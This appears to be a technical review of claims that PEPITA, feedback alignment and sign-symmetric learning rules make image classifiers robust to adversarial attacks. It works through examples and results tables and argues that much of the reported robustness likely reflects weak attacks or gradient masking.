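PEPITA avoids the weight transport problem because no layer's update uses the weights of the layer above it. If the output is already correct, the error e is zero, so the two passes are identical and the weights do not change. The entries of F are small (Dellaferrera and Kreiman list a standard deviation of about 0.004 for CIFAR-10), so the second pass changes each pixel value only slightly.

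### A worked update

An example network has two inputs, two hidden units that pass positive values unchanged, and one output. The input is x = (1, 0.5), the rows of W₁ are (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4), and W₂ = (1, −1). The target is 1 and F = (−0.1, 0.1).

In the first pass, the hidden activity is h₁ = (0.7, 0.4) and the output is 0.3, so e = −0.7. Multiplying F by e gives (0.07, −0.07), and the modified input is (1.07, 0.43). In the second pass, the hidden activity is h̃₁ = (0.728, 0.386). The difference is

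h₁ − h̃₁ = (−0.028, 0.014)

Backpropagation would instead send e back through W₂, giving δ₁ = (−0.7, 0.7). This has the same signs as PEPITA's signal, so both rules make the first hidden unit more active and the second less active, which raises the output towards 1. PEPITA's signal is 25 times smaller for the first unit and 50 times smaller for the second.

| Update | PEPITA | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
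| First row of W₁ | (−0.030, −0.012) | (−0.70, −0.35) |
| Second row of W₁ | (0.015, 0.006) | (0.70, 0.35) |
| W₂ | (−0.510, −0.270) | (−0.49, −0.28) |

With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of PEPITA raises the output from 0.3 to 0.352, while one step of backpropagation raises it to 0.522. Most of PEPITA's increase comes from the output layer, since changing W₂ alone would raise the output to 0.346.

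The hidden signal is useful here only because F happens to suit the weights. As long as the modified input changes the hidden activity only slightly,

h₁ − h̃₁ ≈ −(W₁Fe) ⊙ σ′(z₁)

This is the backpropagation formula for δ₁ with −W₁F in place of W₂ᵀ. In the example, −W₁F is (0.04, −0.02), which points in roughly the same direction as (1, −1). Reversing the sign of F would give a hidden signal of (0.028, −0.014), and the first layer would learn in the wrong direction.

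With a random F, the hidden signal is initially as likely to be wrong as right. It becomes useful because the forward weights adapt to F. Dellaferrera and Kreiman measured the angle between F and the product of the forward weights in a network learning MNIST. It started near 90°, meaning the two were unrelated, and rose to about 120° as accuracy improved. When they replaced the error signal with random noise, or set F to zero, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above chance but well below PEPITA's.

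*Forward Learning with Top-Down Feedback* (Srinivasan, Mignacco and colleagues, 2023) calls this approximation adaptive feedback alignment. Its feedback, −W₁F, changes as training updates W₁, whereas the feedback in ordinary feedback alignment is fixed. Networks trained with the approximation closely matched PEPITA's accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If PEPITA's kind of feedback makes a network with one hidden layer robust, ordinary feedback alignment might do so too.

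### Accuracy and depth

PEPITA comes close to backpropagation in small networks. Dellaferrera and Kreiman compared PEPITA, backpropagation and feedback alignment in two kinds of network. The fully connected networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and the convolutional networks had one layer of 32 filters (small patterns of weights that the network applies across the whole image).

| Network | Dataset | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment | PEPITA |
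|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 98.63% | 98.42% | 98.01% |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 55.27% | 53.82% | 52.57% |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-100 | 27.58% | 24.61% | 24.91% |
| Convolutional | MNIST | 98.86% | 98.50% | 98.29% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 64.99% | 57.51% | 56.33% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 34.20% | 27.15% | 27.56% |

PEPITA benefits less than backpropagation from a better architecture. On CIFAR-10, switching to a convolutional network raised accuracy by 9.7 points with backpropagation and 3.8 with PEPITA, so backpropagation's lead grew from 2.7 points to 8.7.

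PEPITA is also limited in depth. Srinivasan and colleagues used it to train fully connected networks of up to three hidden layers without losing accuracy. They reached five hidden layers by normalising the activity in each layer, but accuracy fell as they added layers. They also adjusted F during training to match the forward weights better, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 24.69% to 27.07%, compared with 29.36% for backpropagation. They acknowledge that PEPITA and similar rules are still less accurate than backpropagation and scale less well.

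PEPITA can also fail on simple tasks. In *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026), it did not learn sin(x) in an unusual type of network that uses noise during computation. It failed with all three strengths of input modulation tried, though other settings might have worked.

### How the robustness comparison worked

Tristany Farinha and colleagues used the fully connected architecture, with 1,024 hidden units and a softmax output, which converts class scores into probabilities. They added a bias term to the hidden layer because it improved accuracy. Their datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used the same architecture and nominal loss (squared error) for both rules, and trained for up to 100 epochs.

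They tried 50 learning rates for each combination of rule, dataset and type of training. They normally kept the rate with the highest clean accuracy on validation images, which were held back from training. They then trained five networks from different random seeds and averaged their test accuracies.

The main attack was PGD with 40 steps, a step size of 0.1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. It used the true gradient, computed through the forward weights, whichever rule the network was trained with. This is a stronger test than the one in Akrout's earlier study of feedback alignment, where the attacker used the random feedback weights. For adversarial training, Tristany Farinha and colleagues kept the clean images in the training set and added attacked ones.

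### The loss of clean accuracy

The table combines their results for ordinary training and for adversarial training with PGD. Drops in clean accuracy and gaps are in percentage points, and a negative drop means that clean accuracy rose.

| Dataset | Learning rule | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Clean-accuracy cost | Robust, adversarial training | Clean-robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
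| MNIST | Backpropagation | 98.58% | 98.73% | −0.2 | 89.93% | 8.8 |
| MNIST | PEPITA | 98.16% | 98.18% | 0.0 | 97.30% | 0.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Backpropagation | 90.52% | 85.16% | 5.4 | 67.42% | 17.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PEPITA | 86.46% | 83.73% | 2.7 | 83.19% | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Backpropagation | 57.05% | 35.83% | 21.2 | 8.58% | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PEPITA | 52.15% | 45.12% | 7.0 | 44.94% | 0.2 |
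| CIFAR-100 | Backpropagation | 27.54% | 12.45% | 15.1 | 2.11% | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | PEPITA | 25.88% | 22.30% | 3.6 | 2.9% | 19.4 |

On MNIST, neither rule loses clean accuracy, so that dataset cannot be used to test whether PEPITA reduces the drop. On the other three datasets, PEPITA loses less clean accuracy than backpropagation. Clean accuracy varied by less than a point between seeds, which is too little to explain the differences on the two CIFAR datasets.

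PEPITA's lower starting accuracy does not fully explain its smaller losses. On CIFAR-10, it starts 4.9 points behind backpropagation and ends 9.3 points ahead. On Fashion-MNIST, backpropagation stays ahead in clean accuracy, so PEPITA's smaller loss there could partly reflect its lower starting accuracy.

The CIFAR-100 result does not support a better trade-off, because the PEPITA network lost little clean accuracy but kept only 2.9% accuracy under attack. The case for PEPITA therefore depends mainly on whether its 44.94% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is real.

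Backpropagation's loss of 21.2 points is also nearly twice what ResNet-18 lost at the usual budget of 8/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 is more than nine times as large. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks perform badly when trained against strong attacks, so a network with one hidden layer could be expected to do poorly. At the usual budget, backpropagation might lose far less and leave PEPITA little room to improve on it.

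### What the figures of 0.26 and 8.05 measure

The study's best-known result is that PEPITA's adversarial accuracy decreases by an average of 0.26%, compared with 8.05% for backpropagation, "for the same natural accuracies". These figures are gaps between clean and robust accuracy on MNIST, though a reader could easily mistake them for losses of clean accuracy. They also appear in the abstract of the first version, titled *Efficient Biologically Plausible Adversarial Training*.

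Tristany Farinha and colleagues chose 13 values of clean accuracy between 96% and 99%. For each value and each learning rule, they looked for the learning rate that gave the best accuracy under attack while keeping clean accuracy close to that value. They trained five networks at each chosen rate, subtracted accuracy under PGD attack from clean accuracy, and averaged the differences over the 13 values.

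Matching the networks by clean accuracy is better than comparing gaps alone, because between two networks with equal clean accuracy, the one with the smaller gap has the higher robust accuracy. Doubling the number of epochs did not help backpropagation, so its larger gap was probably not due to insufficient training. But the comparison covers only the easiest dataset, and the 13 settings differ in learning rate, whereas a trade-off curve like the one in the previous section comes from varying the training budget. The settings also include only learning rates that did well against PGD, which is a problem if some of those networks make the attack fail without being robust.

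### Training against a one-step attack

Tristany Farinha and colleagues repeated the experiment using FGSM instead of PGD during training. This table shows clean accuracy, the drop in clean accuracy compared with ordinary training, and accuracy under both attacks.

| Dataset | Learning rule | Clean | Clean-accuracy cost | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Backpropagation | 98.93% | −0.4 | 91.04% | 86.25% |
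| MNIST | PEPITA | 98.00% | 0.2 | 97.91% | 97.81% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Backpropagation | 84.90% | 5.6 | 66.31% | 57.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PEPITA | 80.70% | 5.8 | 80.68% | 80.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | Backpropagation | 51.56% | 5.5 | 45.06% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | PEPITA | 41.22% | 10.9 | 41.22% | 41.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Backpropagation | 26.59% | 1.0 | 2.51% | 1.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | PEPITA | 17.89% | 8.0 | 17.68% | 17.53% |

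They conclude that PEPITA gains more from this form of training, which takes less computation, because its accuracy barely falls when the attack changes from FGSM to PGD. But PEPITA no longer has an advantage in clean accuracy. It loses about twice as much as backpropagation on CIFAR-10, eight times as much on CIFAR-100, and slightly more on the other two datasets.

Backpropagation's small losses on the CIFAR datasets mean little, since those networks have almost no accuracy under PGD. On CIFAR-10, the drop from 45.06% under FGSM to 0.05% under PGD looks like the catastrophic overfitting that Teymourian and colleagues describe. Tristany Farinha and colleagues write that neither rule suffers from it, since PGD accuracy does not drop to zero, but 0.05% is about five correctly classified images in the 10,000-image test set.

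Part of that drop could simply be because the PGD attack was larger than the attacks used in training. The paper gives a step size of 0.1 and a maximum distortion of 0.3 for both attacks, so it is unclear whether FGSM moved each value by 0.1 or by 0.3. If it was 0.1, the PGD attack was three times as large, which would make PEPITA's ability to withstand it even more surprising.

Genuinely robust networks usually do worse when the attacker takes more steps, as Mądry and colleagues' network did. On CIFAR-10, the PEPITA network's average accuracy was the same on FGSM images as on clean ones, and 40 steps of PGD lowered it by only 0.22 points.

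### Robustness from the learning rate alone

Tristany Farinha and colleagues also report that PEPITA is "intrinsically" robust, meaning that it can resist attacks after training only on clean images. It did so only when they chose the learning rate by accuracy on attacked validation images. When they chose it by clean accuracy, the accuracy of networks trained with either PEPITA or backpropagation fell to 2.5% or less under PGD.

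| Dataset | Learning rule | Rate chosen by clean accuracy | Clean | PGD | Rate chosen by PGD accuracy | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Backpropagation | 0.123 | 98.58% | 2.50% | 0.378 | 94.22% | 92.72% |
| MNIST | PEPITA | 0.255 | 98.16% | 0.06% | 0.378 | 97.69% | 97.56% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Backpropagation | 0.051 | 90.52% | 1.96% | 0.273 | 44% | 23% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PEPITA | 0.016 | 86.46% | 0.00% | 0.037 | 80.65% | 80.48% |
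| CIFAR-10 | Backpropagation | 0.008 | 57.05% | 0.00% | 0.039 | 10.00% | 9.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | PEPITA | 0.012 | 52.15% | 0.00% | 0.025 | 41.82% | 41.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | Backpropagation | 0.035 | 27.54% | 0.00% | 0.180 | 9.08% | 0.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | PEPITA | 0.029 | 25.88% | 0.00% | 0.061 | 17.10% | 16.76% |

This robustness comes with a loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, PEPITA's clean accuracy is 10.3 points lower than with the best learning rate for clean images, a larger loss than with PGD training. Backpropagation does worse on that dataset, with a clean accuracy of 10.00%. A classifier would get the same score by giving every image the same label, so the network learned nothing. On Fashion-MNIST, backpropagation's clean accuracy varied by 34 points between seeds, which suggests that some of the networks learned and others did not.

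PEPITA's measured robustness changes abruptly with its learning rate. Roughly doubling the rate on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under PGD attack from zero to 41.73%, and increasing it by about half on MNIST raised that accuracy from 0.06% to 97.56%. These networks were not trained on adversarial images.

On MNIST, backpropagation shows the same effect. At a learning rate of 0.378, a network trained only on clean images had 92.72% accuracy under PGD, compared with 89.93% for the network trained on PGD examples. The cause therefore cannot be unique to PEPITA's feedback. The learning rate of 0.378 is also above the paper's stated search range of 0.001 to 0.3.

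PEPITA's results on CIFAR-100 follow the learning rate more closely than the type of training. At rates of 0.041 and 0.061, PGD accuracy was about 17%, although one set of networks had trained on FGSM examples and the other on clean images alone. At rates of 0.021 and 0.029, it was below 3%, although the networks at 0.021 had trained on PGD examples. This suggests that the figures don't measure true robustness, since training against PGD, the strongest attack, should not have given one of the worst results.

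Choosing among 50 learning rates by PGD accuracy favours networks on which PGD works badly. It cannot distinguish networks that resist the attack from those that only mask the gradients it uses. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that even TRADES can produce gradient masking at certain batch sizes, penalty weights and learning rates.

This kind of selection does not explain the results for networks trained on PGD examples, because Tristany Farinha and colleagues chose those learning rates by clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, PEPITA used a learning rate of 0.012 in both ordinary and adversarial training, and its PGD accuracy rose from zero to 44.94%, so adversarial training did have an effect there. But adversarial training favors any weight change that lowers the loss on the images the attack produces, including one that blocks the attack's gradients. The attack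 would then produce nearly harmless images, and training on them should lower clean accuracy only slightly.

### Is a budget of 0.3 plausible on CIFAR-10?

With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.3 lets the attacker move each value by up to 76 of its 255 levels. The attacker can erase all detail in the middle tones by setting every value between 0.2 and 0.8 to the same mid-grey, and can move darker and brighter values to within 0.2 of it. The budget also exceeds the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 test and training images of different classes, which is 0.220, so the attacker can turn at least one test image into an exact copy of an image from another class.

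This attack reduced the accuracy of the PEPITA network trained only on clean images from 41.82% to 41.73%, a loss of about 9 of the roughly 4,180 test images it had classified correctly. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench loses about 2,000 correct answers in 10,000 at a budget of 8/255. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to almost zero as the budget rose to 32/255 (about 0.125, less than half of 0.3), with or without the added defence.

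A network with low clean accuracy can have a small gap between clean and adversarial accuracy because it responds only to coarse patterns such as overall colour. That could explain part of PEPITA's result, but the attacker can also change coarse patterns. Shifting every pixel in a region by 0.3 in the same direction greatly changes the region's average brightness or colour.

The budget would be less extreme if the pixels were on a different scale, and Tristany Farinha and colleagues do not state how they scaled them. They took their architectures and training schemes from Dellaferrera and Kreiman, who scaled images to run from 0 to 1. Dellaferrera and Kreiman's published code for *PEPITA* divides each pixel value by 255 when it loads images for the fully connected networks. The robustness study has its own code, which may scale pixels differently, so a scale of 0 to 1 is likely but unconfirmed.

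The budget would still be large on other common pixel scales. If values ran from −1 to 1, a change of 0.3 would equal about 38/255 on the usual scale. Some researchers divide CIFAR-10 pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.25, which would make the change about 19/255, still more than twice the standard budget. On a scale of 0 to 255 the attack would be negligible, but the pixels can't have been on that scale, because the same attack reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks from more than 50% to zero.

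That collapse also shows that the attack worked on some networks. If it failed on others, the cause is probably their weights. Those networks may be so confident that their softmax output barely changes with the input, and the computed gradient rounds to zero. Dellaferrera and Kreiman found that PEPITA gives the output layer a much wider spread of weights than backpropagation does, with a few very strong connections. This could contribute to such confidence.

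The attack's step size of 0.1 may have weakened it slightly, because PGD then crosses the whole budget in a few steps and cannot make fine adjustments. The study used the attack library AdverTorch, whose documentation, as listed on Ecosyste.ms, has an example with the same budget and number of steps but a step size of 0.01. The larger step size alone is unlikely to account for a gap of less than a tenth of a point, since it also reduced other networks' accuracy to zero.

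### The missing gradient-free attack

A gradient-free attack such as Square could help show whether the PEPITA networks are robust or only mask their gradients. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* gives the example of two earlier defences that looked more robust under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks than they were. Attacks that used only the models' outputs showed that they were masking their gradients.

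An evaluator could also run two simpler checks that need no gradient from the PEPITA network. The first is to create adversarial examples on a backpropagation network and try them on the PEPITA network. The second is to move each pixel value in a test image 0.3 of the way towards the matching value in an image from another class. If either kind of image fooled the PEPITA network more often than PGD did, the PGD figures would be wrong. All of these tests would take little compute on a network with a single hidden layer.

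If PEPITA passed these tests, its CIFAR-10 classifier would be by far the most robust relative to its own clean accuracy. If it failed, the measured gaps would be meaningless, and its smaller loss of clean accuracy would not be an advantage, since losing 7.0 points without becoming robust is no better than losing 21.2 and becoming slightly robust.

### Differences in the loss and the baseline

The two rules also differ in how they update the output layer. Tristany Farinha and colleagues state that both used squared error, but the update they give for PEPITA's output layer is the error multiplied by the hidden activity. With a softmax output, this is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, except that it uses activity from the second pass. The backpropagation update for squared error has an extra factor, the slope of the softmax, which shrinks as the network becomes confident.

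PEPITA's output layer therefore keeps learning when the network is confidently wrong, while one trained by backpropagation with squared error almost stops. A fairer comparison would include backpropagation with cross-entropy, which Dellaferrera and Kreiman used in their original experiments. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the difference in robustness, real or apparent, comes from the way the error reaches the hidden layer.

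The baseline is also weak by current standards. An ordinary backpropagation network in the study has 57.05% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 95% for a ResNet-18. Even a real advantage at this level of accuracy might not carry over to better classifiers, because PEPITA has so far been used to train only shallow networks and falls further behind backpropagation when the architecture improves.

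### The study's stated limits and later work

Tristany Farinha and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only FGSM and PGD, and they recommend testing other attacks, including ones that do not use the network's weights. They also leave open how width, depth and the initial weights affect the result, and whether learning F would change it. They suggest that PEPITA's separate feedback pathway makes it robust, but say that this still needs a theoretical explanation and tests with other learning rules.

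An earlier version of the paper adds random noise to backpropagation's error signals to test whether inexact updates are enough to make a network robust. At low noise levels the networks did worse on both clean and attacked images, and at high levels they stopped learning. Noise alone therefore does not reproduce PEPITA's results, although this test used the same kinds of attack.

The retitled version clarifies the attack's budget and adds PGD results for ordinarily trained networks, but keeps the same main results and adds no gradient-free attack. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the study or tested its networks with a stronger attack.

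## Experiments on feedback alignment and sign-symmetric feedback

If PEPITA's reported robustness is real, feedback alignment and related rules might share it. Several researchers have attacked networks trained with random or partly random feedback, and the early studies reported large gains in robustness. Most of those gains appeared because the attacker computed gradients with the feedback weights, which the network doesn't use to classify images. Almost all of these studies trained only on clean images, so they show how far accuracy falls under attack but not how much clean accuracy a network loses through robust training.

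### The feedback matrix in each rule

For layer l of a deep network, the error signal in backpropagation is

δ_l = (W_{l+1}ᵀ δ_{l+1}) ⊙ σ′(z_l)

Feedback alignment puts a fixed random matrix B_{l+1} in place of W_{l+1}ᵀ. Direct feedback alignment skips the layers in between. It multiplies the error at the output, δ_L, by a separate fixed random matrix for each hidden layer:

δ_l = (B_l δ_L) ⊙ σ′(z_l)

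*What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (2026) attributes feedback alignment to Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) and direct feedback alignment to Nøkland (2016). Both rules work only if the forward weights gradually align with the random feedback. The rules are identical in a network with one hidden layer.

Sign-symmetric rules give each feedback weight the same sign as the matching forward weight, but not the same size. There are three common versions:

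- Uniform sign-concordant feedback (uSF) uses sign(Wᵀ), so every entry is +1 or −1, usually multiplied by a constant.
- Fixed random-magnitude feedback (frSF) uses M ⊙ sign(Wᵀ), where M is a matrix of positive random numbers drawn once at the start.
- Batchwise random-magnitude feedback (brSF) uses the same formula but draws a new M after every weight update.

These rules solve the weight transport problem only in part, because the feedback pathway still needs to know the sign of every forward weight.

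In a small example, an attacker uses the same feedback against a network with two inputs, two hidden units that pass positive values unchanged, and one output. The rows of W₁ are (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and W₂ = (0.9, −0.6). Both inputs are 0.5, the loss rises with the output, and the attacker may move each input by 0.1. The attacker sends the output error back through the feedback weights, then through W₁ᵀ, and moves each input in the direction given by the sign of its result.

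| Feedback | Weights used in place of W₂ᵀ | Change to the inputs | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | (0.9, −0.6) | (+0.1, −0.1) | +0.072 |
| uSF | (1, −1) | (+0.1, −0.1) | +0.072 |
| frSF or brSF | (0.2, −0.8) | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.012 |
| Feedback alignment | (0.3, 0.5) | (+0.1, +0.1) | +0.012 |

Every row uses the same network, so the true vulnerability is the same throughout. The attack through random feedback does a sixth of the possible damage, and the attack through frSF slightly helps the network. If the frSF magnitudes had been 0.4 and 0.7 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, the frSF attack would have been as strong as the one through the true weights.

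### Attacks that used the random feedback

Akrout (2019) ran the first such test in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*. Akrout trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, with backpropagation and with feedback alignment, then attacked both versions with FGSM and two ten-step gradient attacks. On MNIST, the feedback-alignment network's accuracy stayed at about 97% for every perturbation budget from 0 to 1, while the backpropagation network's fell to almost zero.

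If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets the attacker turn any image into any other. Only a classifier that gives every image the same label can withstand this, and it would be right for about 11% of MNIST digits. An accuracy of 97% therefore means that the attack failed to find adversarial examples that certainly existed.

The attack failed because it computed the gradient through the network's random feedback weights. Akrout cites earlier measurements in larger networks, where the weight updates from feedback alignment and backpropagation differed in direction by more than 80° in most layers. Unrelated directions differ by about 90°, so an attacker learns very little from such gradients.

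The problem appears in Akrout's own transfer experiment, where adversarial examples made on the backpropagation network fooled the feedback-alignment network on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Examples made with random feedback did not fool the backpropagation network on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they fooled it as the perturbation budget grew, and the feedback-alignment network also lost accuracy under its own attack, though more slowly than the backpropagation network.

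Akrout's abstract describes the result as "actual robustness". In *ROPUST*, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) instead took it to show that attacking a network with the feedback used to train it works badly. They therefore did not use direct feedback alignment to attack the defence they were testing, which was trained with it.

### The BioTorch benchmark

Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout extended the comparison to deeper networks and to all five alternative rules, using BioTorch, a software library they wrote for the purpose. They trained each network with both plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The table gives clean accuracies.

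| Rule | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, SGD | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, Adam | ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 91.37% | 89.99% | 69.61% |
| uSF | 89.95% | 89.41% | 65.03% |
| brSF | 88.98% | 88.92% | 62.79% |
| frSF | 88.80% | 88.78% | 63.50% |
| Feedback alignment | 67.84% | 70.41% | 14.75% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 54.06% | 67.84% | 17.55% |

With SGD on CIFAR-10, backpropagation misclassified 8.63% of the test images, feedback alignment 32.16% and direct feedback alignment 45.94%. The sign-symmetric rules came within three points of backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and within seven on ImageNet. Changing only the optimiser shifted the accuracy of direct feedback alignment by almost 14 points, so this choice can distort a comparison between rules.

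Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout then attacked the ResNet-20 networks with FGSM and three versions of PGD, at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.1. Networks trained with feedback alignment or direct feedback alignment lost very little accuracy. Those trained with backpropagation or sign-symmetric feedback lost much more, although brSF and frSF lost less than uSF.

On the usual pixel scale, a budget of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. A network that kept most of its 70% accuracy at that budget would be far more robust than the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench, despite being trained without adversarial examples.

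The rules with the flattest curves also had the lowest clean accuracy. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout interpret this as the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But inaccurate feedback could produce the same pattern without any trade-off, because it makes learning harder and also weakens attacks that rely on it. They attribute the difference between the sign-symmetric rules to such inaccuracy, since the random magnitudes in brSF and frSF make the gradients noisier than those of uSF.

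The gradient-free Square attack avoids this problem, and none of the alternative rules had an advantage over backpropagation against it. This evaluation used only 500 test images, so chance alone can shift an accuracy by a few points, but an advantage as large as the one under gradient attacks would have been obvious.

Networks trained with feedback alignment and the sign-symmetric rules still resisted one gradient-free attack, the few-pixel attack, better than the backpropagation network did. In this attack, the attacker may change only one to five pixels, but by any amount. The result is evidence that the learning rule can affect some kinds of vulnerability, but we can infer little from it about ℓ∞ robustness.

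Despite these mixed results, *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) cites a benchmark of such rules, apparently this one, as showing "intrinsic robustness" under both white-box and black-box attacks.

### Attacks through the forward weights

One direct test of the early results is to correct the attack without changing the networks. Lin and Sengupta (2025) did this for both ordinary and spiking networks in *Toward Spiking Neural Network Local Learning Modules Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Units in a spiking network accumulate input over time and send a brief pulse when the total crosses a threshold, much as neurons do. Some of the spiking networks were recurrent, meaning each layer also received its own pulses from the previous time step.

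Lin and Sengupta compared backpropagation, feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment and a "local error" rule. The local error rule gives each layer its own loss, computed by passing the layer's activity through a fixed random matrix. They used versions of LeNet for images and a three-layer convolutional network for DVS Gesture, a dataset of hand movements recorded with a camera that registers changes in brightness. The table gives clean accuracies, averaged over five runs.

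| Rule | MNIST, ordinary | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, spiking | CIFAR-10, recurrent spiking | DVS Gesture, spiking | DVS Gesture, recurrent spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 99.30% | 74.41% | 74.50% | 76.59% | 90.00% | 90.68% |
| Feedback alignment | 99.03% | 71.12% | 71.16% | 73.23% | 89.69% | 90.38% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 98.23% | 68.34% | 68.20% | 70.09% | 87.05% | 88.79% |
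| Local error | 98.19% | 64.61% | 63.20% | 64.65% | 86.29% | 86.97% |

Lin and Sengupta chose small networks so that the alternative rules' difficulty with depth would not distort the comparison. In these networks, feedback alignment is only about three points behind backpropagation on CIFAR-10, compared with 20 or more in BioTorch's ResNet-20. Underfitting is therefore less likely to explain any difference in robustness between the two rules.

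Starting with backpropagation, they first replaced the transposed weights in the backward pass with random matrices, one layer at a time. FGSM became weaker with each replacement until the effect levelled off at four layers.

They then built what they call a hybrid attack:

1. Create a second network with the same architecture, set up for backpropagation.
2. Copy the trained weights of the target network into it.
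3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input by backpropagation through the copied weights.
4. Perturb the image along this gradient and give it to the target network.

For an ordinary network, the copy computes exactly the same outputs as the target, so this is a correct white-box attack. Tristany Farinha and colleagues used the same kind of attack on PEPITA. Attacking a spiking network requires one more approximation. A pulse either occurs or doesn't, which leaves no useful slope, so the attacker substitutes the slope of a smooth function.

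When the attack used each rule's own feedback, the alternative rules looked more robust than backpropagation on all three datasets, most clearly on CIFAR-10. The hybrid attack did much more damage to the same networks. It was also stronger when it used PGD, when it targeted ordinary networks, and when the attacker had to copy weights from a separately trained network instead of the target. The first version of the paper still listed these networks' greater robustness as a finding, but a later revision describes the apparent advantage as "largely an artifact" of the attack.

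Lin and Sengupta measure damage as the fraction of its clean accuracy that a network loses, which slightly favours networks with lower clean accuracy. If an attack reduced both the backpropagation and the local-error spiking networks to 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the first would have lost 73% of its clean accuracy and the second 68%, despite being equally accurate under attack. A small advantage on this measure therefore would not show that a learning rule had made a network more robust.

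Two advantages remained under the hybrid attack, but both concern the type of network rather than the learning rule. Recurrent spiking networks resisted it better than other spiking networks, except those trained with feedback alignment on CIFAR-10. Spiking networks also resisted it better than ordinary ones, though this could be partly an artifact too, because the attacker's gradient is exact for an ordinary network but only approximate for a spiking one.

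The attacks were also fairly weak by current standards. PGD took only three steps of 0.07, each larger than the study's biggest CIFAR-10 budget of 16/255. Stronger attacks would probably lower all the accuracies further.

### Fine-tuning with sign-symmetric feedback

Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025), in *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*, tried to combine the accuracy of backpropagation with the supposed robustness of the other rules. They took three networks pretrained on ImageNet with backpropagation (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18), added a new output layer to each, and fine-tuned all the weights with a sign-symmetric rule. For comparison, they repeated the process using backpropagation for the fine-tuning.

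Under FGSM and five-step PGD attacks, the networks fine-tuned with sign-symmetric rules were consistently more accurate than those fine-tuned with backpropagation, by up to 71.88 points. The accuracy of the ResNet-18 fine-tuned with backpropagation had dropped to zero at a perturbation budget of 0.1, while the accuracy of the sign-symmetric networks declined gradually.

Berriche and colleagues also ran Boundary and HopSkipJump, two gradient-free attacks that use only the network's final decisions. Boundary starts from a heavily altered image that the network misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original. HopSkipJump estimates which direction to move the image from the network's decisions on many slightly different images. The table averages their published figures over the three networks and the three datasets they attacked (CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MS COCO, a set of everyday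 scenes).

| Fine-tuning rule | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Boundary | Accuracy under HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 81.9% | 27.4% | 28.1% |
| uSF | 82.6% | 22.2% | 26.0% |
| frSF | 81.9% | 28.8% | 25.0% |
| brSF | 79.9% | 27.1% | 20.8% |

No sign-symmetric rule does better than backpropagation under both attacks, and the individual results vary widely. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 93.75% with backpropagation, 96.87% with uSF, and 90.62% with both frSF and brSF. Under the Boundary attack, accuracy was 9.38% with backpropagation, 6.25% with uSF, and 18.75% with both frSF and brSF. On MS COCO, ResNet-18's accuracy under the same attack was 68.7% with backpropagation and 18.7% with uSF.

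Much of this variation is probably noise. Berriche and colleagues state that they attacked 5,000 images per dataset, but every classification accuracy in their tables is a multiple of 1/32, apart from rounding. This suggests that each accuracy comes from a single batch of 32 images, in which one image changes the result by 3.1 percentage points. A network with a true accuracy of 90% would often score from 84% to 97% on such a sample.

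The ResNet-18 fine-tuned with backpropagation scored 53.12% on clean MS COCO images and 68.7% under the Boundary attack. An attack cannot raise accuracy on the same images if those already misclassified count as errors, so the two figures probably come from different images. The clean accuracies therefore cannot show that sign-symmetric fine-tuning does not reduce accuracy on clean images, because a loss of several points could easily go unnoticed.

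The study also covers image retrieval, in which a network turns each image into a short binary code and finds others with similar codes. On ImageNet with VGG-16, attacks at a budget of 0.5 reduced a standard measure of retrieval quality to about 12% after fine-tuning with backpropagation, but only to about 40% with the sign-symmetric rules. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker could have turned every query into the same uniform grey image, making the queries impossible to tell apart. The 40% score must again reflect a weak attack.

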